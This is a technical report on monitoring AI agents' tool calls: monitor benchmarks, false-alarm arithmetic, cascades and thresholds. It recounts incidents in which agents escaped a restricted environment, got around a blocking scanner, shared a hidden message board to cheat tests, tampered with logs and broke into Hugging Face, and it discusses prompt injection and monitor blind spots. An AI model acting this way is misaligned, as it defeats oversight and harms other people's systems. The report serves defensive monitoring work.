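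Agent-Sentry did worse on tasks that other researchers had written. Sequeira and colleagues fitted one version's rules to runs from two existing benchmarks, AgentDojo and AgentDyn. On held-out runs, this version blocked 93.2 percent of attacks and allowed 87.1 percent of harmless runs. The abstract's higher figures, 94.3 and 95.1 percent, come from testing the rules on the same runs used to fit them. The version with the learned classifier, trained only on the team's own dataset, blocked 90.9 percent of attacks but allowed only 64.4 percent of harmless runs.

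Part of the drop comes from the wording of the benchmark requests. A typical request is to read a file and pay the bill in it, so the recipient and the amount both come from an untrusted source. Sequeira and colleagues consider this unrealistic and expect users to give at least one of the important details. That is plausible for payments but less so for coding, where a user may ask the agent to fix the bug described in a report and almost all the details come from the report.

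Chen, Hu and Wang (2026), in *Safety Sentry*, trained a 4-billion-parameter judge to choose between running a call, asking the user and refusing. Their examples came from five public benchmarks and from agents working on real, self-hosted business software, including ticketing and health-record systems. Safety Sentry chose correctly in 91.0 percent of test steps, compared with 72.7 percent for Claude Opus 4.7, the best general-purpose model tested. The comparison favours Safety Sentry because it was trained on 7,767 examples labelled in the same way as the test. On an email service that it had not seen in training, its lead shrank from 18 points to 4.5, and it asked needless questions on 16.5 percent of harmless steps, up from 5.1 percent.

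Safety Sentry's check before each action took 1.57 seconds, which adds about 42 percent to the 3.75 seconds the agent otherwise took per step. Llama Guard 3 took 0.15 seconds per check on the same type of GPU. It writes only about three tokens, while Safety Sentry writes 78 on average, including a reason and, where needed, a question for the user. An average coding request involves 10.8 tool calls, so the checks would take 17 seconds with Safety Sentry and 1.6 seconds with Llama Guard. The study doesn't report Llama Guard's accuracy on these steps, so it can't show whether Safety Sentry is worth the extra time.

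ProbGuard has the least direct evidence for agents that handle files and email. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues tested it on a driving simulator, where no language model controlled the car, and on a simulated household robot controlled by GPT-4o mini. They learned each predictive model from 30 recorded runs, although by their own analysis a statistical guarantee would need at least 185.

In the driving tests, ProbGuard warned of the violation in all seven scenarios. At the most lenient threshold, it warned 0.01 to 15.84 seconds ahead and raised no false alarms. At the middle threshold, it flagged 75 percent of safe runs. The strictest threshold gave the longest warning, 38.66 seconds, but that warning has little practical value because the same threshold flagged every safe run.

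The household results show a similar trade-off. When ProbGuard stopped the robot at every predicted danger, almost no runs were unsafe, but the robot failed most of the tasks it would otherwise have completed. When ProbGuard instead added a warning to the robot's instructions, 14.1 percent of runs were unsafe and the robot completed 47.7 percent of its tasks.

ProbGuard also assumes that the current state contains everything relevant to what happens next. In the contract example, the state therefore has to record whether the agent has read an outside page. Otherwise, ProbGuard can't distinguish opening a contract after reading such a page from opening one without having read it.

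### What a small attack set can show

Aegis blocked all 48 of its test attacks. If those were a random sample of the attacks an agent will face, the miss rate would be below about 6 percent with 95 percent confidence. But only two of the 48 were attempts to send data out, as in the contract example, and blocking both is compatible with a miss rate as high as 78 percent for such attempts at the same confidence level.

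Yuan and colleagues also assembled the attacks from published techniques rather than sampling them at random, and Aegis's patterns target the same kinds of attack. The test therefore shows that Aegis intercepts the calls and that its patterns work as intended, but not how Aegis would handle an attack that the pattern writers didn't anticipate. The researchers acknowledge this limit.

A small test set can still reveal specific faults. All six of Aegis's false alarms were legitimate database queries whose conditions contained the word "OR", and an operator can make an exception for that tool. The overall false alarm rate of 1.2 percent is less informative, because an agent that mostly queries databases would probably trigger more alarms. Aegis's speed results generalise more easily because they depend little on which attacks the test includes. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds and the 99th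 percentile was 23.1 milliseconds, although a remote installation would add network time.

Larger self-built datasets have similar problems. The 2,081 attacks in Agent-Sentry's dataset reuse injection goals from the two older benchmarks, paired with many user tasks, so the attacks held out for testing probably resemble those used in training. In another test, Agent-Sentry blocked 90.8 to 92.3 percent of attacks across three injection styles, which supports the claim that wording matters little to a classifier that doesn't read the text. But an attacker who knew about the monitor could change more than the wording, and the researchers say their judge can't reliably detect a forged invoice that looks genuine.

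### What happened at OpenAI in 2026

None of these four monitors reads the agent's reasoning text. Two episodes at OpenAI offer some evidence about monitoring that text and also show what people do with alerts.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model built to work alone for very long periods. In one test, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked for a public contribution on GitHub. The model spent an hour getting out of its restricted environment and then posted on GitHub. OpenAI closed the contribution quickly, but other participants had already seen it, and several later record entries cite it. In another task, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions. A scanner blocked one attempt, and the model got around the scanner. It said it was doing this in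 both its comments to the user and its reasoning text.

OpenAI therefore had the actions, the reasoning text and the scanner's block as evidence. It found the problems while monitoring the model's limited internal use, but it doesn't say how long finding them took. It paused access, trained the model to remember instructions better over long runs and built a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory. The monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who decides whether to continue.

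To test the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of situations in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught "considerably more" misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be of low severity. OpenAI gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate, and the model didn't necessarily repeat the same behaviour in the replays. One missed action was a command to kill every process the model was allowed to kill. It did no damage because it timed out, so its low severity rating may partly reflect luck.

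The second episode was much more serious. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, during tests of their hacking ability. OpenAI's technical report, published in August, lists several earlier signals.

| Date | What OpenAI could see | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | A team noticed agents exchanging messages through a shared internal service and reaching the internet without permission | The significance of the messages was still not apparent to incident leaders in early July |
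| 27 June | A security tool reported agents scanning the internal network | Responders traced this to a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that it need not stop |
| 5 July | An alert followed the failure of the shared service | Responders found that agents had taken control of the service, took it offline and blocked the routes they had identified |
| 8–13 July | Agents reached the internet again and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI did not detect the activity until 19 July |
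| 19–20 July | OpenAI detected suspicious activity and connected it to Hugging Face | It informed Hugging Face and began containing the agents |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that OpenAI missed some warning signs and failed to act on others. Staff investigated the alert of 27 June, which came two weeks before the break-in. A more sensitive detector would not have helped if they still saw no reason to stop the test.

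During the break-in, the agents ran without some of the monitoring that OpenAI had already built. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' safeguards as reduced, and the technical report specifies that they ran without the production system's automatic review. OpenAI had deliberately disabled some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. An operator can measure those abilities with monitoring on, because a monitor that only alerts staff doesn't change what a model can do.

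OpenAI has since increased its scrutiny of agents' reasoning text, tools and actions, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). It also plans automatic alerts that reach staff within 30 minutes of a severe incident. That is much shorter than the 11 days between 8 and 19 July, but an agent that takes six seconds per step can still take 300 steps in that time. If staff can't respond quickly enough, OpenAI plans to have them pause the activity.

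OpenAI claims that its current reasoning-text monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible because the agents discussed much of their activity in writing, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what to look for. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, objects that a monitor may detect misbehaviour in one trajectory and still not produce a usable alert when it is run on millions. To answer this objection, OpenAI would have to report how many alarms the same monitor raises on ordinary runs.

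### Harm spread over steps and agents

A monitor that checks calls one at a time can approve every step of a harmful plan. An agent might copy the contract into a draft report on Monday and publish the report on Tuesday, and each step could look like normal office work.

OpenAI addresses this by reviewing the whole trajectory, which works if the record includes all the relevant steps and the judge can still find them in a long history. A median Codex step has a context of about 116,000 tokens, so a judge that reads everything before each call has far more to process than one that reads a short excerpt. Attaching labels with a few facts to the data requires less processing. For example, a label could record that a report contains text from a confidential contract, and the monitor could check it when the agent publishes the report, even in a later session. But the operator has to choose the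 labels in advance, and the software has to preserve them whenever the agent copies or rewrites the text.

Monitoring each agent's whole trajectory may still miss harm that many agents cause together. One agent may find something that another uses, so neither trajectory contains the whole plan. Wijk and Cotra of METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices examining the Hugging Face incident (*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). In his summary, Greenblatt (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents in separate test environments used the unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

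An operator can respond by monitoring what the agents share, such as networks, accounts and internal services. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July both came from monitoring at this level. Large numbers can also help a monitor that reads individual trajectories. If it had only a 1 percent chance of flagging each of 700 agents, and those chances were independent, it would flag at least one with a probability of

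$$1 - 0.99^{700} \approx 99.9\%$$

The real chances of detection would not be independent, because the agents ran on only two models and the same monitor would judge them all. If the monitor missed one agent, it would probably miss many. Still, the agents did not all reason alike. A passage quoted in the online discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* describes an agent that decided not to take part and called the activity malicious in its reasoning. A monitor could have treated that statement as a warning about the whole group.

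### What the user allowed

Judging an action often requires knowing what the user permitted, which requests rarely state explicitly. In the GitHub case, a monitor given only the benchmark's instructions would have classified the public contribution as correct. To flag it, the monitor also needed the separate instruction to use only Slack.

Safety Sentry can let an action run, refuse it, or ask when permission is unclear. It can also read a short profile of the user's preferences. Chen and colleagues tested it on the same actions with and without a profile, in cases where adding the profile changed the correct answer. Safety Sentry was right in 88.4 percent of cases without the profile and 87.0 percent with it, while Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 72.5 to 56.5 percent. The profiles named the specific tools or items concerned, so the test was easier than working out permission from a vague preference.

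Stored permissions also give attackers a new target. Some test profiles simulated an attack in which someone had planted an instruction to ignore a safety limit. Operators should therefore keep permissions where neither the agent nor the content it reads can change them.

Most agent steps start without a new message from the user, and an agent working overnight may have nobody to answer its questions. The operator can let it continue with other tasks that don't depend on the answer while it waits for a reply.

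### What the log leaves out

A log of tool calls contains only the calls that pass through the monitored software. Aegis, for example, doesn't cover calls that an agent makes by another route. Agent-Sentry examines calls with outside effects and ignores the agent's replies, so it would not stop a reply with a link to a fraudulent website.

The Hugging Face incident shows why someone should also watch the effects of an agent's actions. Hugging Face disclosed the break-in on 16 July, three days before OpenAI detected suspicious activity on its side. An operator that watches only its own machines and network can miss effects on other people's systems, and may learn about them only from the victim. A contact address that someone reads even at night may therefore be a useful part of the monitoring.

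Agents may also tamper with logs. Greenblatt reports that some attempted this while trying to make the test accept their cheating. Aegis signs each log entry and includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so anyone who checks the log can detect a later change. Checking the log can't reveal a call that never reached Aegis.

### Reasoning text that leaves out the reason

Reasoning text may not reflect the computation that leads to a tool call. The agent in the contract example could send the email without mentioning the hidden instruction, or give a plausible reason that did not influence its choice.

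The best argument for monitoring reasoning text is that the text can be useful even when it is incomplete. A model that carries out a long plan often has to write down intermediate steps to use them later, and agents that cooperate through messages have to put their requests in those messages. The OpenAI model that got around the scanner wrote that it was doing so. The argument is strongest for plans with many steps and much weaker for the contract email, which an agent can write without a plan.

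The known cases also can't show how often reasoning text reveals misbehaviour. Investigators find an incident more easily when the agent has explained it in its reasoning, so incidents with uninformative reasoning may be missing from the record. Reasoning text could also become less informative if developers trained a model to avoid the monitor's alarms, because the model might learn to leave out incriminating sentences.

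A monitor may misread even honest reasoning text. According to Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Greenblatt found that AI-generated analysis was often wrong, overconfident, hard to understand or missing key details. The article treats this as a reason to doubt reasoning-text monitoring, but the criticism applies more to a monitor's explanations than to its alarms, because explaining a week of activity by 1,200 agents is harder than noticing one agent planning a break-in. Staff should read the original text before dismissing an alarm.

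An operator can limit the damage from incomplete reasoning text by scoring the action and the text separately and using the higher score. Suppose a judge gives the contract email a score of 0.8 based on the action and 0.1 based on the reasoning text, and the threshold is 0.5. If the monitor averages the scores, the result is 0.45 and the email goes out. If it uses the higher score, it holds the email. Using the higher score causes more false alarms, because one mistakenly high score is enough to stop the agent.

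## Thresholds, rare harms and escalation to a costlier monitor

Suppose a company's agents make 1,000,000 tool calls a day, and 10 of them are harmful. A monitor with 93 percent recall flags about 9 of the 10. If its false-positive rate is 0.5 percent, it also flags about 5,000 harmless calls, so only about one alarm in 540 is correct. At two minutes per alarm, reviewing every alarm takes 167 hours, a full day's work for 21 people.

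Better recall would hardly help, because even 100 percent recall would add less than one correct alarm a day. The false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 100,000 for half of the alarms to be correct.

Precision is the share of alarms that are correct. If $\pi$ is the share of calls that are harmful, $r$ the recall and $f$ the false-positive rate, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f}$$

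Recall and the false-positive rate describe the monitor, but $\pi$ describes the traffic. The table applies the same monitor to different traffic.

| Harmful share | Precision | False alarms per correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.5% | 0.005 |
| 8% | 94% | 0.06 |
| 2% | 79% | 0.26 |
| 0.1% | 16% | 5.4 |
| 10 in a million | 0.19% | 538 |

Published tests mostly resemble the upper rows. Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, examined eleven evaluations and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16 to 86 percent of the test samples. In their own tests, a detector with an AUROC of 0.879 had a precision of 7.6 percent when 2 percent of sessions were attacks, or 12 false alarms for each correct one. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its precision on a balanced test set would be about 80 percent. Changing only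 the share of difficult harmless sessions moved precision between 3.9 and 11.7 percent.

Even researchers who correct for the rarity of harm tend to assume that it is fairly common. *StepShield* (2026) calculates a precision of 60 percent for a model judge with 95.4 percent recall and a 5.6 percent false-positive rate, assuming that 8.1 percent of cases are harmful. If only 10 cases in a million were harmful, that judge would raise almost 5,900 false alarms for each correct one. *PreAct-Bench* (2026) uses 8 percent, a figure for malicious user queries that is only a proxy for how often models misbehave. Even at that rate, no model in the test had both a miss rate of at most 25 percent and a precision of at least 70 percent.

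### False alarms over a whole trajectory

A false-positive rate per call understates how often a monitor interrupts a long task. If each harmless step has a probability $f$ of a false alarm and the errors are independent, the probability of at least one alarm in $T$ steps is

$$1 - (1-f)^T$$

A harmless 200-step trajectory has an 18 percent chance of triggering at least one alarm when $f$ is 0.1 percent, and a 63 percent chance when $f$ is 0.5 percent.

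A monitor's false alarms within a trajectory usually aren't independent, because an agent that works on the same files tends to trigger the same mistake repeatedly. If the monitor falsely flags an average of 0.1 percent of steps, the share of 200-step trajectories with a false alarm could be anywhere from 0.1 to 20 percent. It is 0.1 percent if the monitor flags every step of a few trajectories and none of the others, and 20 percent if no trajectory has more than one false alarm.

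Suppose 2 percent of trajectories involve database work, and the monitor wrongly flags 5 percent of the steps in those trajectories and none elsewhere. The average false alarm rate is still 0.1 percent per step, but only 2 percent of trajectories have an alarm, with about ten alarms each. The total number of alarms is the same as with independent errors. The operator may be able to fix the problem with a single exception, but until then the database agents can hardly work.

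In Claude Code's auto mode, a classifier approves or denies the agent's actions in place of the user. At one customer, Gusto, about 10 percent of sessions included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives a false-positive rate of 0.4 percent per call. At that rate, about 10 percent of 26-call sessions would include a false denial if errors were independent. Some of Gusto's denials were presumably correct, though.

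After a false denial in auto mode, the agent receives the reason and continues the task by looking for a safer route. Claude Code escalates to the user only after three denials in a row or twenty in total. If false denials were independent, three in a row would occur in about one in 80,000 sessions of 200 calls. The true rate is probably much higher, because an agent's second attempt often resembles its first.

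An operator can also set the threshold for whole trajectories directly. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, developed a method for predicting whether an agent will complete its task correctly, and the same procedure could limit false alarms about harm. The operator collects harmless trajectories, records the highest score in each and chooses a threshold that few of these maxima exceed. Each trajectory contributes only one number, so dependence between its steps doesn't matter. To limit alarms to a share $\alpha$ of harmless trajectories with confidence $1-\delta$, the operator needs at least

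$$n = \frac{\ln \delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

of them. For 1 percent of trajectories at 95 percent confidence, that is 299, and for 0.1 percent it is 2,995. The limit holds only while new trajectories resemble the collected ones, so a move from 50-step to 500-step tasks would require a new threshold.

Sadhuka and colleagues apply this to the probability of the scores so far in a bad trajectory divided by their probability in a good one, updating the ratio at each step. If the operator knew both probabilities exactly, flagging a trajectory when the ratio reaches $1/\alpha$ would limit the false alarm rate to $\alpha$ without any further data. For a 1 percent limit, the threshold would be 100. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026) notes that this threshold can be too strict for trajectories of limited length, so a threshold fitted to data may catch more bad trajectories.

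### What a second monitor can and can't correct

A cascade reduces false alarms by sending the cases that a cheap monitor flags to a better one. If the first monitor costs $c_1$ per call and escalates a share $e$, and the second costs $c_2$, the expected cost per call is

$$C = c_1 + e\,c_2, \qquad e = \pi r_1 + (1-\pi) f_1$$

When harm is rare, $e$ is almost equal to $f_1$, the first monitor's false-positive rate.

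An earlier version of the system by Cunningham and colleagues, without probes, illustrates the formula. Its first classifier used about a third as much compute as the second and escalated about 10 percent of traffic. If the first uses 1 unit, the cascade uses 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.3 units, compared with 3 for running the second on everything. The first stage accounts for 77 percent of the cascade's compute, which matches the share they report. Making the second stage more efficient would save little, but replacing the first with a probe, as they later did, removes most of the compute.

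If both monitors must flag a call before the system blocks it, the cascade's recall $R$ and false-positive rate $F$ are

$$R = r_1 \, r_{2|1}, \qquad F = f_1 \, f_{2|1}$$

Here $r_{2|1}$ is the share of escalated harmful calls that the second monitor flags, and $f_{2|1}$ is the share of escalated harmless calls that it flags. Since $r_{2|1}$ can't exceed 1, $R$ can't exceed $r_1$. If the first monitor misses 2 of 10 harmful calls, the cascade catches at most 8, however good the second monitor is.

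Auto mode's classifier has two stages. The first makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. The second reasons about the actions that the first flagged.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removed 95 percent of the false alarms but also let through about 11 percent of the overeager actions that the first stage had caught. The test included only 52 such actions, so the true miss rate could be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as having the user's consent. For example, it treated a request to clean up a pull request as permission to overwrite the shared history.

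The first stage can also decide clear cases itself, whether benign or harmful, as Agent-Sentry's classifier does, and defer only cases that score between two thresholds. When Kramár and colleagues deferred about 8 percent of prompts from a probe to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the error was lower than with either alone, although the error bars overlapped widely. Since the probe costs almost nothing to run, deferring 8 percent costs about a twelfth as much as running Flash on every prompt. Another setting of the cascade had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. Recall is still limited because the language model never receives attacks that score below the lower threshold.

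The effect of shared errors depends on how the operator combines the two monitors. Suppose a cascade blocks a call only when both monitors flag it. The first wrongly flags 6 percent of harmless calls, and the second would wrongly flag 1 percent if it examined every call. If their errors are independent, the cascade blocks 0.06 percent of harmless calls. If the first monitor also flags every harmless call that the second would wrongly flag, the cascade blocks the full 1 percent, about 17 times as many. A second monitor that makes the same errors as the first therefore removes fewer false alarms than its own accuracy suggests.

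Shared misses matter most when the second monitor also examines calls the first has cleared. If each monitor misses 10 percent of harmful calls, the pair misses 1 percent when their misses are independent, but 10 percent when they miss the same calls. In a cascade, the second monitor never receives the calls the first has missed, so it makes no difference whether it would have missed them too.

People can miss the same dangerous actions as a classifier, too. Anthropic had a research vendor show 1,053 paid testers a clearly dangerous command in one of their permission prompts. The testers stopped 143 of the commands, and the classifier blocked 937. Of the 116 that the classifier missed, the testers stopped 6, although about 16 would be expected if the errors were independent. Adding the testers would have raised the share caught only from 89.0 to 89.6 percent. The comparison comes from the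 classifier's developer, and the testers knew that the project wasn't theirs, which may have made them less careful.

### Watcher Live as a worked case

Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, introduced a new version of its blocking monitor for coding agents, Watcher Live, in September 2026. *Announcing Watcher Live* gives the share of actions each stage handles in the company's own traffic. The last column applies those shares to a million calls.

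| Stage | Share of actions | Per million calls |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules approve or deny | 55% | 550,000 |
| A cheap model (GPT-5.6 Luna) scores the rest | 45% | 450,000 |
| A costlier model (Claude Opus 4.7) scores what the first escalates | About 6% | 60,000 |
| Watcher blocks the action or asks the user | Under 0.1% | Under 1,000 |

If the expensive model costs ten times as much per call as the cheap one, the cascade costs about a tenth as much as running the expensive model on every call. Apollo Research estimated from 7,500 calls in real sessions that Watcher adds 3 to 5 percent to the agent's cost and 6 to 8 percent to its running time, or 18 to 24 seconds for a coding request that takes five minutes.

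The accuracy figures come from a synthetic set of 1,965 tool calls, which Apollo Research made by inserting failures of a chosen severity, from 1 to 10, into real trajectories. Watcher caught 92.9 percent of the cases rated 8 to 10, including all those rated 9 or 10, and blocked none of the harmless calls, which were rated 1 to 3.

There are several reasons to expect worse results in production. The seller ran the test and chose the models and thresholds that did best on its own evaluations. The blocking threshold is severity 6, but the two headline figures leave out severities 4 to 7, where a wrong verdict is most likely. The company found that models such as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol labelled cases best, and checked the labelling against more than 100 human judgements, but Watcher's own models belong to the same two families. If a family has a blind spot, the label and the verdict could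 both be wrong, and the test would count the miss as a success.

Watcher's rules also limit its recall. They approve read-only actions by default, but the company's severity scale gives a 5 to reading a credentials file unnecessarily. Unless an operator adds an exception for such files, neither model scores that read, even if the threshold is strict.

The absence of false blocks is weaker evidence than it seems. If the true false-positive rate is $p$, the probability of no false block in $n$ independent harmless calls is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence makes this probability 5 percent:

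$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

Apollo Research doesn't say how many of the 1,965 calls were harmless. If 600 were, the true rate of false blocks could be as high as 0.5 percent, or 5,000 a day at a million calls a day, the same number of false alarms as in the opening example. Even if all 1,965 were harmless, the rate could be as high as 0.15 percent, or about 1,500 false blocks a day. The calls also come from only 900 sessions, and similar calls from one session provide less evidence than independent ones. To show that false blocks stay below 10 a day, an operator would need about 300,000 harmless calls with no false blocks.

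The company's real traffic gives a tighter limit, because Watcher blocked fewer than 1 in 1,000 actions there, counting both correct and mistaken blocks. In a million calls with 10 severe cases, that could still mean nearly 1,000 blocks, of which about 9 stop severe cases. Some of the others might stop lesser violations that the operator also wants to prevent.

### Choosing the threshold

Low precision can be acceptable if a false alarm does little damage. In the opening example, blocking is worthwhile if one harmful call would do more damage than about 540 false blocks. If a false block only makes the agent retry once, preventing the deletion of a database easily justifies blocking. If each alarm stops work until somebody answers, far fewer harms are serious enough to justify it.

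Kramár and colleagues made this trade-off by choosing thresholds with the false-positive rate on ordinary prompts weighted ten times as heavily as the miss rate on attacks, because real attacks are very rare. Even so, at 10 attacks in a million prompts, this weighting treats one missed attack as being as bad as 10,000 false alarms.

An operator can find out how many alarms a threshold would produce by running the monitor on real traffic without letting it block anything. AgentGuard's *Latency and deployment modes*, documentation for an agent security tool, recommends this monitor-only mode for measuring false positives before enforcement. The operator stores the scores and calculates what share of calls each possible threshold would have flagged. When harm is very rare, this share is close to the false-positive rate.

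A trial with no alarms doesn't show whether a monitor can detect a real failure. In *Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026), a monitor for silent failures ran for twelve days in a live agent system and raised no alarms. Precision was therefore undefined, and the study's protocol, fixed in advance, did not allow a precision figure to be reported. The trial did show that the monitor didn't flood anyone with false alarms.

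A severity score makes the trial more useful than a yes-or-no answer does, because the operator can change the threshold without running the monitor again. Watcher's score takes into account what the user authorised, how many people the action affects and whether anyone can undo it. Actions rated 1 to 3 always run, and those rated 9 or 10 are meant to be blocked for everyone. The operator decides what to block in between, so a bank might block from 4 upwards and a hobby project only from 7.

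If people review the alarms, their time also limits the threshold. One reviewer who spends two minutes per alarm can handle 240 in an eight-hour day. Out of a million calls, the monitor can then flag at most 0.024 percent, about a twentieth of the rate in the opening example. Its usefulness depends on how much harm it catches at that flag rate. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) compares monitors this way for a different problem, agents that wrongly claim to have completed a task. When each monitor could flag 10 percent of trajectories, a small classifier found 72 percent of the false claims, while the strongest model judge found 13 percent, barely more than random selection would.

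Reviewers may also become less accurate when reviewing takes up their whole day. In Anthropic's experiment, testers stopped about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

A threshold can also go out of date when agents get new tools. Abbasi and colleagues trained their detectors normally, then masked some tool names during testing to make those tools look unfamiliar. When fewer than about half of the test calls used familiar tools, the ranking of the detectors reversed, and thresholds from training no longer worked. An operator who adds many tools should repeat the trial before relying on the old threshold.

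### Measuring what the monitor misses

Reviewing alarms can't reveal the harmful calls a monitor missed. Random checks of cleared calls can, but when harm is this rare, they find too few misses to estimate recall. In the opening example, the monitor misses 0.7 harmful calls per million, so reviewers would have to read about 1.4 million cleared calls, on average, to find one.

The practical alternative is for the operator to insert known harmful cases. The operator copies a real trajectory, replaces one tool call with a harmful one and runs the result through the monitor without executing it. If the monitor flags 93 of 100 such cases, its recall on cases of that kind is probably between 86 and 97 percent. The cases have to enter before the first stage, because a test that sends them straight to the costlier model measures only $r_{2|1}$ and doesn't count the cases that the rules and the cheap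 model would have missed.

In *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's automatic reviewer for Codex on synthetic cases because the company's own traffic contained too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3 percent of overeager actions and 99.3 percent of actions caused by injected instructions. The second figure fell to 90.2 percent when the category also included destructive deletions and data tampering, though the researchers considered most of the additional misses too minor to block.

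The reviewer checks only actions that would leave the sandbox, the restricted environment in which Codex normally works. In an illustrative sample of 10,000 actions from internal use, 9,280 stayed inside. The reviewer examined the other 720 and denied 7. Its recall therefore does not measure how well it catches harm inside the sandbox, such as the deletion of a project file that the agent is allowed to edit.

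Inserted cases measure real recall only to the extent that they resemble real harm. Auto mode missed 17 percent of the real overeager actions but 5.7 percent of the synthetic data leaks. The two sets contain different kinds of harm, so the use of synthetic cases doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, an operator who had tested only the synthetic leaks would have expected a miss rate about a third of the one for real overeager actions.

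The operator should also keep some cases hidden from whoever tunes the monitor. Anthropic did this in a pilot with Apollo Research, which attacked auto mode, shared some of the successful attacks and held others back. The strengthened classifier caught about half of the hidden attacks that the original had missed, but it missed about 2 percent of those the original had caught. Across both groups, the miss rate fell from 12 to 7 percent. Anthropic warns against treating 7 percent as the miss rate on real traffic, because the attacks were designed to find the classifier's weaknesses.
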